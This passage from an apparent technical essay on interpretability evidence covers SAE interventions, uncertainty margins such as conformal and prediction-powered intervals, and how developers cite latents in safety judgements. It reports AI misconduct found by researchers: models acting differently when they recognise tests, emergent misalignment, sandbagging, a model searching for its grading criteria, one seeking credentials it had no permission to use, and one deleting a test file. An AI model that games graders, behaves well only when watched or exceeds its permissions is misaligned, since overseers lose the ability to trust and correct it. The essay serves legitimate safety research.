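However, the tests in these case studies were coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents, often had to set them to negative multiples of their normal values, and picked the layer at which the change had the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm the direction of an effect than its size.

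### Tests in the original network since then

Two papers from 2026 add controls that make interventions more informative. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studies how Qwen3 models choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model predicts "an". In the graph, latents for "accountant" activate latents that promote "a" or "an", as if the model had planned the noun first.

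Hanna and Ameisen ablated the planning latents on examples that models got right, and multiplied the latents by five on examples the models got wrong. Ablation made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplication made it more likely. Neither had much effect where "a" was correct. Multiplying randomly chosen latents did not help, though ablating them occasionally did harm.

They then repeated the interventions with all other latents frozen, so that the planning latents could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, which is evidence that the intermediate step matters. This control addresses the problem that direct edges are nearly certain to pass. The ablations are more reliable evidence about normal behaviour than the multiplications, which used unnaturally high values.

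*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1, an image-generation model, and compared latents chosen from a graph with latents chosen by simpler methods. In one task, correcting an object's habitual colour, latents from the graph succeeded more often than the target latent alone with equal budgets. They also destroyed the object less often than latents chosen because they were active together.

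The people who labelled the images for these comparisons did not know which intervention had produced each image. Mazur and colleagues also chose which graphs to keep before they knew whether the interventions would work, which reduces the risk of reporting only successes. During an intervention, a transcoder replaced the MLP where the latent was edited, but the rest of the network ran normally, including 38 blocks that the graphs do not cover. The results show that the graphs are useful for choosing what to change, but not that every edge is correct.

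An auditor could test the claim about multiple-choice format, test recognition and refusal with similar controls:

1. Lower the latents for multiple-choice format in the original network, with the reconstruction errors left in place, and measure both the latents for tests and the number of refusals.
2. Repeat this while holding the latents for tests at their original values.
3. Make changes of the same size to random latents with similar activity.
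4. Run all three with attention frozen, to test the graph, and again with attention free, to see what the network does normally.

Suppose the network refuses 60 of 100 requests. Lowering the format latents reduces refusals to 40, but doing so while holding the latents for tests at their original values reduces them only to 55. About 15 of the 20 lost refusals then depend on the latents for tests, and the other 5 on some other route. If refusals fell to 40 in both cases, the proposed middle step would be wrong, even if the graph had a high completeness score.

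## Combining the errors into one stated uncertainty

An intervention in the original network measures the effect of one latent, from one dictionary, on the prompts tested. Claims about networks usually also cover untested prompts and concepts that another dictionary might divide differently. Such claims need a margin of error that combines the SAE's prediction error with the variation between prompts and between dictionaries.

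Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to produce this margin. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete or generalises. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers seldom report circuits with estimates of uncertainty. Statisticians who work with emulators have methods for most of the problem, but applying them to SAEs is mostly a proposal.

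| Step | In statistics | For SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the target quantity | Established | Done for some interventions, for example by Guo and colleagues |
| 2. Predict it from the SAE on held-out prompts | Established for emulators | Proposal |
| 3. Measure it in the network on the same prompts | Established | Established, as ablation with the reconstruction error in place |
| 4. Model the difference between the two | Established, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term | Proposal |
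| 5. Add the variance between dictionaries | Established for random samples | Proposal, since a few training runs are hardly a random sample |
| 6. Check that the intervals cover new cases | Established | Proposal |

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An auditor wants to know how much a latent labelled "the model suspects it is being tested" contributes to refusals. The output is the logit of the word that begins a refusal, which is the network's raw score for that word before conversion to a probability. The target quantity is the average change in this logit when the auditor removes the latent's contribution and leaves the reconstruction error in place. The average is over prompts of the kind used in the audit and over SAEs trained with the same settings.

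In the spliced network, each unit of the latent's value adds 0.6 to the logit. The auditor picks 200 held-out prompts on which the latent has a value of 3, so the SAE predicts that ablating the latent will change the logit by −1.8 on each. The auditor then does the ablation in the original network on the same prompts. Four more dictionaries have a matching latent, and the auditor repeats the ablations with each. For simplicity, suppose the prediction is −1.8 for all five.

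The measured effect minus the predicted effect averages +0.5, so the SAE overstates the effect. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.9 between prompts and 0.4 between dictionaries. The average effect and its variance are then

average effect = −1.8 + 0.5 = −1.3

variance of the average = 0.9² ÷ 200 + 0.4² ÷ 5 = 0.00405 + 0.032 = 0.036

The standard error is the square root of 0.036, or 0.19, and two standard errors are 0.38. The average effect therefore lies between about −1.68 and −0.92. A change of −1.3 divides the odds of the refusal word by about 3.7.

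For one new prompt and a single new dictionary, nothing averages out, so the auditor adds the full variances:

standard deviation = √(0.9² + 0.4²) = √0.97 = 0.985

Two standard deviations are 1.97, so the range around −1.3 is −3.27 to 0.67. Including the uncertainty in the −1.3 itself would widen the margin only to 2.01. The auditor can say that removing such latents lowers the refusal logit on average, but not that it does so on any particular prompt, because the range includes zero.

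Variation of this size is realistic. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of individual connections in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. In the example, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.7.

Correcting an average prediction by a measured difference is standard practice outside interpretability. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues prove in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that this correction gives valid intervals for large samples, however the predictions were made. Poor predictions widen the interval but do not bias it. In engineering, Kersting and Kohler review a more flexible version in *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020). This version fits a second model to the differences between a fast surrogate and real measurements, such as 100 drop tests of a suspension system, and adds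 that model to the surrogate.

### The independence assumptions

The variances add up in this way only if the 200 prompts are independent draws from the kinds of prompt the claim covers and the five dictionaries are independent draws from the SAEs it covers. The variation between dictionaries must also be unrelated to the variation between prompts.

Two standard errors correspond to 95 percent confidence only when the standard deviations are well known. Baker, Barbillon and colleagues warn in *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) that treating estimated values as exact leaves out part of the uncertainty. Here, 89 percent of the variance of the average comes from a spread estimated from only five dictionaries. The usual correction for small samples raises the multiplier from 2 to about 2.6 and the margin from 0.38 to 0.49. Without this correction, the confidence level would be about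 90 percent.

Raising the number of prompts to 2,000 would only reduce the margin from 0.38 to 0.36, whereas using 20 dictionaries would reduce it to 0.22.

Related prompts contain less information than independent ones. Suppose the auditor wrote the 200 prompts from 20 templates, ten from each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 prompts then contain about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin rises to 0.47. Guo and colleagues treat groups of prompts with different answers or lengths as independent when they calculate their intervals, and note that groups sharing a template would need a different calculation.

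Dictionaries can also share errors, as when an L0 that is too low makes every run learn the same mixture of features. Such an error does not show up in the spread between runs, and averaging does not reduce it. A shared error with a standard deviation of 0.4 would raise the margin from 0.38 to 0.89. Measuring the ablation in the network does not remove this error, because the measurement is exact only for the direction the auditor removed, which may not match the concept it is supposed to represent.

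The calculation also assumes that the auditor did not pick the latent for its large effect on these 200 prompts. If the auditor found the latent through a search, they need to measure its effect on new prompts and correct for the number of latents tested.

### Differences between kinds of prompt

A single correction of +0.5 may be wrong for every kind of prompt. Suppose that 160 of the 200 prompts are chat messages, with an average difference of +0.3, and the other 40 are multiple-choice questions, with an average difference of +1.3. The overall average is still +0.5, but the effect is −1.5 on chat messages and −0.5 on multiple-choice questions. The auditor should report both effects.

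The spread can also differ between kinds of prompt. Baker and colleagues describe emulators whose variance depends on the input, which for an SAE could be the length or format of the prompt.

Kersting and Kohler describe a remedy for small samples: adding artificial cases with a difference of zero, which pulls the correction towards zero. This makes sense if the surrogate is usually right. In the example, the SAE is known to overstate the effect, so it would be safer to pull the correction for a rare kind of prompt towards the overall average of +0.5.

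### Checking coverage

Coverage is the share of new cases whose true value falls inside the interval. To check it, the auditor needs prompts that were not used in the calculations above. With 100 new prompts, about 95 measured effects should fall inside a 95 percent interval. Chance alone could easily produce any count from 91 to 99, but a count of 85 would mean that the interval is too narrow. If all 100 fall inside, the interval may be too wide.

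The check is weak for rare kinds of prompt. If the new sample contains only ten jailbreaks and the interval covers eight of them, the auditor has learned little, because a correct interval would cover eight or fewer about 9 percent of the time.

One new dictionary is not enough either, so the auditor should repeat the check with several. A single dictionary's deviation from the average applies to all 100 prompts, so they are not 100 independent tests of the range of 1.97. The range covers about 97 percent of prompts if the dictionary is typical, but about 90 percent if its effect is two standard deviations from the average.

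No one can check the interval for the average in this way, because there is only one true average and the auditor does not know it. The method for computing the interval can instead be tested in a simulation where the true value is known. Guo and colleagues did this at the sample sizes they had used. Their intervals for ablation effects contained the true value about as often as intended, but those for one component of the error in probe predictions contained it less often than intended. Asiaee repeated a similar test 500 times for each setting. The simplest intervals contained the true value every time, so they were wider than necessary, and a refined kind contained it 93 to 100 percent of the time.

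### Conformal intervals

The range for a new prompt assumed that the differences follow a normal distribution. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by reading the margin directly from past errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe, which would work as follows for one dictionary:

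1. Estimate the correction of +0.5 on 100 of the prompts.
2. For each of the other 100 prompts, calculate how far the measured effect lies from the corrected prediction of −1.3, ignoring the sign.
3. Sort these distances and take number (100 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, which is the 96th smallest.
4. Use that distance as the margin on either side of −1.3 for a new prompt.

The method works because the distance for a new prompt from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 distances. The probability that it is at most the 96th smallest is therefore at least 96 ÷ 101, or 95.05 percent. This holds however bad the SAE is, although a bad SAE gives a wide interval.

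Researchers already use the method for emulators. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) reports that coverage was between 87 and 96 percent regardless of the number of calibration runs, and that this number mainly affected the width of the intervals.

The 95 percent coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. With 100 calibration prompts, the actual coverage of one interval typically lies between about 90 and 98 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes.

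Small calibration sets are common in safety work because the important cases are rare. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, encountered this problem in aircraft design, where engineers need error margins for specific parts but have few data for each. They propose a guarantee about the one interval a researcher actually has. For example, if an auditor has 20 jailbreak prompts, a 95 percent conformal interval extends to the largest of the 20 distances, and there is a 36 percent chance that it covers less than 95 percent of jailbreaks. With 59 prompts, the usual rule would stop at the 57th smallest distance, but extending the interval to the largest would reduce this chance to just under 5 percent.

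An interval can also have the right coverage overall but too little for one group. Suppose the standard deviation of the differences is 0.5 on ordinary prompts and 2.4 on jailbreaks, which make up a tenth of all prompts. The overall standard deviation is still 0.9. A 95 percent conformal margin based on a large sample would be about 1.65, which covers almost every ordinary prompt but only 51 percent of jailbreaks. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each group and, where the groups are known in advance, calibrating each one separately.

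Five dictionaries are too few for a 95 percent conformal interval that allows for a new dictionary. The effect for a sixth dictionary has only a 5 in 6 (83 percent) probability of falling within the largest distance seen among the first five. Reaching 95 percent takes at least 19 dictionaries. With fewer, the auditor has to assume a distribution for how the effect varies between dictionaries and has too little data to test that assumption well.

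### Normal, conformal and worst-case margins compared

A third approach uses only the largest difference that could occur. If the differences always lie within a range of 10 logits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent margin for the average over n prompts:

margin = 10 × √(ln 40 ÷ 2n)

For 200 prompts and a single dictionary, this is 0.96, compared with 0.13 under a normal approximation. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate for spliced networks relies on the same inequality.

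This caution can make the margin of error much wider. Asiaee measured how well circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads restored GPT-2 small's behaviour on a name-completion task, on a scale from 0 to 1. After 2,000 interventions, the margin was about 0.070 with a Hoeffding method and 0.005 with one that adapts to the observed variance.

Hoeffding's inequality still requires a random sample of prompts. A bound for every possible prompt would have to assume that the reconstruction error always points in the most damaging direction. In Gemma 2 2B, an error in that direction has about 48 times the effect of an equally long error in a random direction. If the spread of 0.9 logits came from errors in random directions, the bound would be about 43 logits.

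The table gives the margins for one dictionary.

| Method | Assumptions | Margin in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Prompts from the same source, normally distributed differences | 1.8 for a new prompt, 0.13 for the average |
| Conformal | Prompts from the same source | The 96th smallest of 100 distances, for a new prompt |
| Hoeffding | Prompts from the same source, differences within 10 logits | 0.96 for the average |
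| Bound for every prompt | Known limits on the error and its effect | About 43 for any prompt |

For an average over 200 independent prompts, the normal approximation is usually adequate, because averages are close to normal even when single differences are not. For a new prompt, the conformal interval is safer, especially at high confidence levels. In the jailbreak example, a 99 percent normal interval would cover only about 97 percent of prompts. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) notes that intervals from Bayesian and ensemble methods also depend on modelling assumptions and generally lack a coverage guarantee.

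### When new prompts differ from the calibration set

All the useful margins in the table require new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts. In the example with two kinds of prompt, if the claim concerns a setting where 80 percent of the prompts are multiple-choice questions instead of 20 percent, the average difference is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.1, and the average effect is −0.7. This is outside the stated interval of −1.68 to −0.92, even though no measurement was wrong.

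An auditor who knows the new proportions can correct for this kind of change by giving more weight to the multiple-choice questions. Asiaee uses similar weights so researchers can search for failures without changing the average they report. In one version, 70 percent of the interventions come from the intended distribution and 30 percent from a sampler that concentrates on likely failures, and the weights correct for the oversampling.

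Weights cannot correct for kinds of prompt that are missing from the calibration set. A kind that makes up one in 1,000 prompts has an 82 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 200. Adversarial prompts are worse, because attackers choose them for their effect, so they have no fixed frequency. In the conformal example, an attacker who used only jailbreaks would reduce the coverage from 95 to 51 percent. Only a bound that covers every prompt would hold against a determined attacker, but a margin of 43 logits is too wide to be useful for an effect of −1.3.

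The interventions have to match as well. Asiaee compared a small image classifier with a simplified version of it by swapping some of their internal values between images and checking whether the two models still gave the same answer. They agreed 99 percent of the time when each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent. Similarly, an interval calibrated on ablations does not apply to steering at five times a latent's normal value.

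The SAE's training data do not have to match the data that the claim is about. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports guaranteed error bars for surrogates even outside their training distribution. An auditor can therefore use an SAE trained on web text for a claim about chat if the calibration prompts come from chat.

Claims about evaluation awareness pose a particular problem because an auditor ran every calibration prompt. If the network recognises these prompts as tests, the differences measured on them may not apply to real use. Recorded conversations with real users would reduce this problem, but they may contain few of the harmful requests that these claims concern.

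### Mistakes that no variance term captures

Suppose the latent actually responds to multiple-choice formatting. The average effect of removing it may still be −1.3, give or take 0.38, and every coverage check may succeed, but the conclusion that suspicion of being tested makes the network refuse more would be wrong. Adding another variance would not help, because the label is not a numerical estimate. Asiaee makes the same distinction between estimating an effect accurately and identifying what it means.

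The auditor therefore has to state the evidence for the label separately. A full statement for the example might read as follows:

- Removing latents of this kind changes the refusal logit by −1.3 on average, give or take 0.38 (two standard errors, 200 prompts, five dictionaries).
- For one new prompt and one new dictionary, the range is −3.27 to 0.67.
- Both figures apply to prompts like those tested and to SAEs trained with the same settings.
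- The figures do not depend on the label "the model suspects it is being tested", which needs its own tests.

### "Ruled out" and "not ruled out"

A range that includes zero is not evidence of no effect, though it is easy to misread that way. History matching avoids this misreading by identifying which values the measurements exclude. The table gives the implausibility of several candidate effects, which is their distance from −1.3 in combined standard deviations. An effect is usually excluded if its implausibility is above 3. This cutoff does not require a normal distribution, because any distribution with a single peak has at least 95 percent of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean.

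| Candidate effect | As the average effect | As the effect for one new prompt and dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8, ruled out | 1.3, not ruled out |
| −1.0 | 1.6, not ruled out | 0.3, not ruled out |
| −1.8 | 2.6, not ruled out | 0.5, not ruled out |
| −3.0 | 9.0, ruled out | 1.7, not ruled out |

The SAE's original prediction of −1.8 lies outside the interval of two standard errors but doesn't meet the stricter cutoff for rejection, so the measurements count against it without ruling it out.

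The method also shows how large an unmeasured error would have to be to change the verdict. The auditor can rule out an average effect of zero until the added error has a standard deviation of about 0.39, which is almost the same as the spread between the five dictionaries. If an error shared by all the dictionaries could plausibly be that large, the auditor should not report that zero is ruled out. The auditor has to estimate the size of a shared error by judgement, because comparing the five dictionaries cannot reveal it.

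### When to measure directly

In the worked example, the auditor could have left out the SAE's prediction and reported the same average and margin. The 200 measured effects average −1.3, and because the prediction was the same every time, they vary exactly as much as their differences from it do.

If the auditor can run the intervention on enough of the relevant prompts, they can measure its effect directly and drop the emulator term. This is often possible, because an ablation needs little more than one extra run of the network. Going through the SAE can even give a worse answer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal bounded the loss of Llama-3-8B at 8.24 bits through the SAE and 5.59 bits directly.

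Predictions are worth using when they follow the real effects closely and are much cheaper to obtain. Suppose that the effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, as do the predictions, and that the differences still have a standard deviation of 0.9. The auditor has 200 measurements and predictions for another 20,000 prompts. For a single dictionary, Angelopoulos and colleagues' formula gives

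variance with predictions = 0.9² ÷ 200 + 2² ÷ 20,000 = 0.00425

variance without predictions = 2² ÷ 200 = 0.02

The margin of two standard errors is 0.13 with the predictions and 0.28 without them. The auditor would need about 940 direct measurements to reach 0.13 without the predictions. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of measurements. According to the paper, researchers who treat predictions as measurements plan samples that are too small.

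Predictions can also help an auditor choose which latents to measure in a dictionary of 100,000. The auditor has only predictions for the rest, so any claim that none of them has a large effect must still include the emulator's margin of error.

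## Reporting findings that a safety judgement depends on

AI developers already cite SAE latents when they judge whether a model is safe. The best-known findings rest mainly on steering experiments.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code, can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle-layer activations on pretraining text, then applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

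"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" ranked the latents by how much their average activity on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000. It then steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. Steering towards these latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest latent, labelled "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role.

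Among the models Wang and colleagues analysed, the rise in this one latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The latent also rose substantially when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The causal evidence is strong too, and a poor reconstruction would not undermine it, because steering leaves the reconstruction error in place. But the size of the effect is probably overstated, because Wang and colleagues selected the ten latents for their effect on the same prompts.

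The evidence does not support treating "toxic persona" as the single unit behind the behaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm latent did increase factual errors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalised misalignment latents during training, but the model was circumventing the penalty by the second pass through the data. A follow-up on other models, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), found that most of the latents with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment, and many responded to the structure of a conversation. However, activations of latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in every model.

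Wang and colleagues call their own case relatively easy. They already knew which behaviour to explain, another model could recognise it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief. Marks and colleagues (2025) took on the harder problem of auditing a model with a hidden objective. When researchers plant an objective, they can check the auditors' answer against it. Repeating such tests on many models would show how often a method misses something that is there.

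### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) examines whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through training, then compared latents in an early version with those in the final one. On scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, the ten latents whose activation had risen most included several for fake or fictional content. Anthropic describes the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity as "stable" across versions but gives no figure for either, so readers can't tell whether the error was large throughout.

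The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four were differences between the activations for contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions in 100 tempting scenarios and mentioned being tested in more than 80 percent of them. Steering away from any of the 14 directions reduced these mentions. For some directions, it also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Steering along ten random latents with the same strength reduced the mentions less and led to no misaligned actions.

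The random latents are a good control, but the size of the effect is less certain. The 95 percent interval for 8 misaligned actions in 100 scenarios runs from about 4 to 15 percent. Anthropic points out that the rate stayed below the 11 percent of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, but 100 scenarios are too few to tell 8 percent from 11. The difference is clear in scenarios about sabotaging research, where steering produced misaligned actions in only one or a few of 50 trials, compared with over 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Steering produced none in scenarios about financial crime.

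The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. None of the ten latents has a label that describes an AI being tested. Their labels include "Fake or suspicious content", "Fantasy / fiction" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Steering away from "Fake or suspicious content" might make the model treat a test as real, but it might also make the model less suspicious of the people giving it instructions. Either change could make it more compliant. Anthropic considers a similar possibility, that the directions mix awareness of testing with ethical tendencies, and says it cannot definitively rule this out.

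Steering also doesn't measure how much a latent contributes to normal behaviour. A latent's value cannot fall below zero, but the researchers subtracted its direction at every token, even where it was inactive. They therefore ran a separate test on 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention testing, the latents' activity predicted misaligned behaviour only weakly, though better than chance. This is consistent with the latents playing a small role, but also with a larger role for latents that are about equally active in every scenario, since these could not explain why the model misbehaved in only some scenarios.

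Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, but described the experiments as "far from airtight". This caution is appropriate because the comparison would have missed a deception latent that was equally active before and after training, or a representation that the SAE had never learned.

### Evidence from later models

Steering had a different result in Claude Opus 4.5, where it reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of posts by an outside researcher. Hua tentatively suggests that different training had made the model rely less on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to behave well. He would trust the result more if steering had eliminated the mentions. A commenter replied that steering might reduce mentions by making the model less willing to voice its suspicions,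 while the suspicions continued to influence it. If so, fewer mentions would be poor evidence that the model was less aware of being tested.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic used SAE latents mainly to find training transcripts to review. Researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts in which a latent reached the top 1 percent of its usual range. They filtered out uninteresting cases, such as a model reading about deception, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. Using one latent, labelled "strategic manipulation", they found a transcript in which the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. This finding does not depend on the label being right, because the search is recorded in the transcript.

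Anthropic relied on two other tools for evaluation awareness, a probe built from contrasting prompts and an activation verbalizer, which is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In automated audits, the verbalizer's descriptions and the model's own words together showed awareness in 7.6 percent of turns, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from internal use, the verbalizer's descriptions showed awareness in only seven. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so the percentages depend heavily on which tool the researchers trusted.

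Two other results from this work show how latents can mislead. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. Steering towards a latent for "unsafe and risky code" suppressed this behaviour because the model began to refuse, but steering away also suppressed it, because the model went about the task by ordinary means. It would therefore be too simple to say that the latent "promotes" or "prevents" such behaviour. In another transcript, the model deleted a test file. The verbalizer described thoughts about a grader on about 10 percent of tokens, but researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to learn one. Verbalizers can invent details, so the case is not conclusive, but an auditor with only the SAE might have reported that the model was not thinking about grading.

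The table compares the three uses of latents against the six kinds of claim.

| Claim | Persona latents in GPT-4o | Test-related latents in Sonnet 4.5 | Misconduct latents in Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Separate misaligned models from aligned ones | Weakly predict behaviour | Find transcripts worth reviewing |
| Label | Based on the texts and tokens most closely linked to each latent | Same kind of evidence, and no label mentions AI tests | Compared with each transcript and often with the verbalizer |
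| One unit | Evidence against it | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Cause | Steering works in both directions | Steering works on some scenarios, with random controls | Direction can depend on strength |
| Circuit | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Absence | Not claimed | Claimed with a caution | Latent missing where another tool found a signal |

### Three views of what SAEs are for

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best for discovering concepts that researchers could not have named in advance. They observe that SAEs have done badly on tasks where the concept is given, such as "find texts about dogs", and well on tasks where the concept has to be found, such as "find what predicts clicks on a headline". The persona latents are an example of the second kind, since few people would have thought to build a probe for sarcasm to explain the effects of training on insecure code. Wang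 and colleagues report that they made faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods.

For a known concept, a simpler tool often works better than an SAE. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2025) on 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods, including linear probes and prompting, detected concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at getting a model to express a concept. Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent gave a similar result. Evaluation awareness is now a known concept, so by this reasoning auditors should start with a probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses probes for this on Llama 3.3 70B, alongside SAE latents to uncover sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

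Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may yet prove competitive on tasks involving known concepts, and that some researchers consider those tasks more important. A harder problem for their view is that it depends on having another way to confirm what an SAE suggests. Such confirmation is easy to get for a finding about a headline, but difficult for a finding that a model suspects something it hasn't said.

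A third view is that imperfect evidence is useful if there is other evidence alongside it. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to "*demonstrate* misalignment", but says that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, *Whatever the Odds*, 2026). His team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it can measure progress, as he and his colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he names the Sonnet 4.5 investigation as an influence on this change.

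Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into interpretable components. As of December 2026, it puts more weight on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Another is that developers increasingly need to find out why a model misbehaved.

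Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are proving workable and already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. This training, like an SAE's, rewards accurate rebuilding. It does not directly reward true descriptions, so they check their findings with independent methods. An SAE is only a partly independent check, because its similar training may lead it to miss the same things.

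### A reporting form

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. A standard form would at least show which limits researchers have measured. The form below has a field for each check and is filled in for the Sonnet 4.5 latent "Fake or suspicious content". "Blank" means the system card's account of the investigation does not give the information.

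| Field | Published record |
|---|---|
| Claim | Steering away from this latent makes the model misbehave more (cause) |
| Target quantity | Change in how concerning another model judges its behaviour to be |
| Network and layer | Several versions of the model, middle layer |
| Dictionary | Over one million latents, judging by their numbering; sparsity blank |
| Prompts | 50 multi-turn audits, plus 100 tempting scenarios similar to some used in training |
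| FVU on these prompts | "Stable" across versions; figure blank |
| FVU along the relevant direction | Blank |
| Change in behaviour after splicing | Blank |
| Probes on activation, reconstruction and error | Blank |
| Matching latents in other dictionaries | Blank |
| Evidence for the label | Researchers read the texts that activate the latent and the tokens it promotes |
| Near misses and missed cases | Blank |
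| Intervention | Steering at every token, with the strength tuned by trial and error |
| Controls | Random latents with the same strength |
| Role in normal behaviour | Predicts misaligned actions weakly, in an earlier version |
| Latents searched | The largest increases on several datasets; correction for the search blank |
| Margin of error | Blank in the text |
| Results that do not fit | No misaligned actions on financial-crime scenarios |
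| Chance of missing a real signal | Blank |

Some blanks are more serious than others. The causal claim rests on steering, so it needs a margin of error but not the FVU, the splicing result or the three probes. Interpreting this latent as "evaluation awareness" depends most on the near misses. Researchers could run the model on a phishing email that a real user has forwarded, on a user's own short story, and on a test with no details that look fake. If the latent fires on the first two but not the third, it responds to fakery and fiction, and steering away from it may simply make the model gullible. The last blank is the most serious for the claim that no deception latent appeared.

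Researchers may fill in a long reporting form mechanically, and readers may mistake its length for rigour. Including a field for results that do not fit the finding gives some protection, because researchers cannot complete it with a standard phrase.

### Choosing the words

A latent with a plausible label is not enough to support the statement "The model represents that it is being tested", because that is a claim about the network. Reports should use stronger wording only as evidence from the network itself accumulates. The examples in the table use invented results.

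| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| The latent fires, and its label comes from the texts that activate it most | "A latent consistent with suspicion of testing was active on 40 of 100 prompts." |
| The label also survives near misses, and a probe on the original activations agrees | "At this layer, the model represents whether a prompt of these kinds is a test." |
| Removing the latent changes refusals more than removing control latents does, but nobody has tested the label | "Removing this latent reduced refusals from 60 to 45 of 100. We do not know what it represents." |
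| Both the label and the effect survive | "The model represents whether it is being tested, and this affects its refusals on these prompts." |
| The effect reverses at higher strengths | "Steering with this latent changes refusals, in a direction that depends on the strength." |

The second and fourth rows use "represents" without equating the representation with a single latent, because other latents may carry part of the same information. To say "this latent is the model's representation of testing", a researcher also needs to show that the latent recurs in other dictionaries and carries most of the information about testing.

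Researchers who report that they found no features of some kind should state what they searched and what the search could have found. "We found no deception features" states neither. A better version would be "None of the 100 latents that rose most on these 500 prompts had a label related to deception. The same search found the relevant latent in 12 of 20 models that we had trained to deceive." Readers can then see that the method misses about two cases in five, at least for the kind of deception the researchers trained into the models.

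### The cost of reporting and the cost of a wrong decision

A developer can err by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. Suppose the first mistake is 50 times as bad as the second. Releasing the model is then the better choice only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1 in 51, or about 2 percent.

Suppose also that, before anyone looks inside the model, the developer puts this probability at 10 percent. Researchers search for signs of danger and find none. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds a real problem with probability d, the remaining probability of danger is

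0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

| Chance of finding a real problem (d) | Probability of danger after finding nothing | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | Hold back |
| 50% | 5.3% | Hold back |
| 90% | 1.1% | Release |

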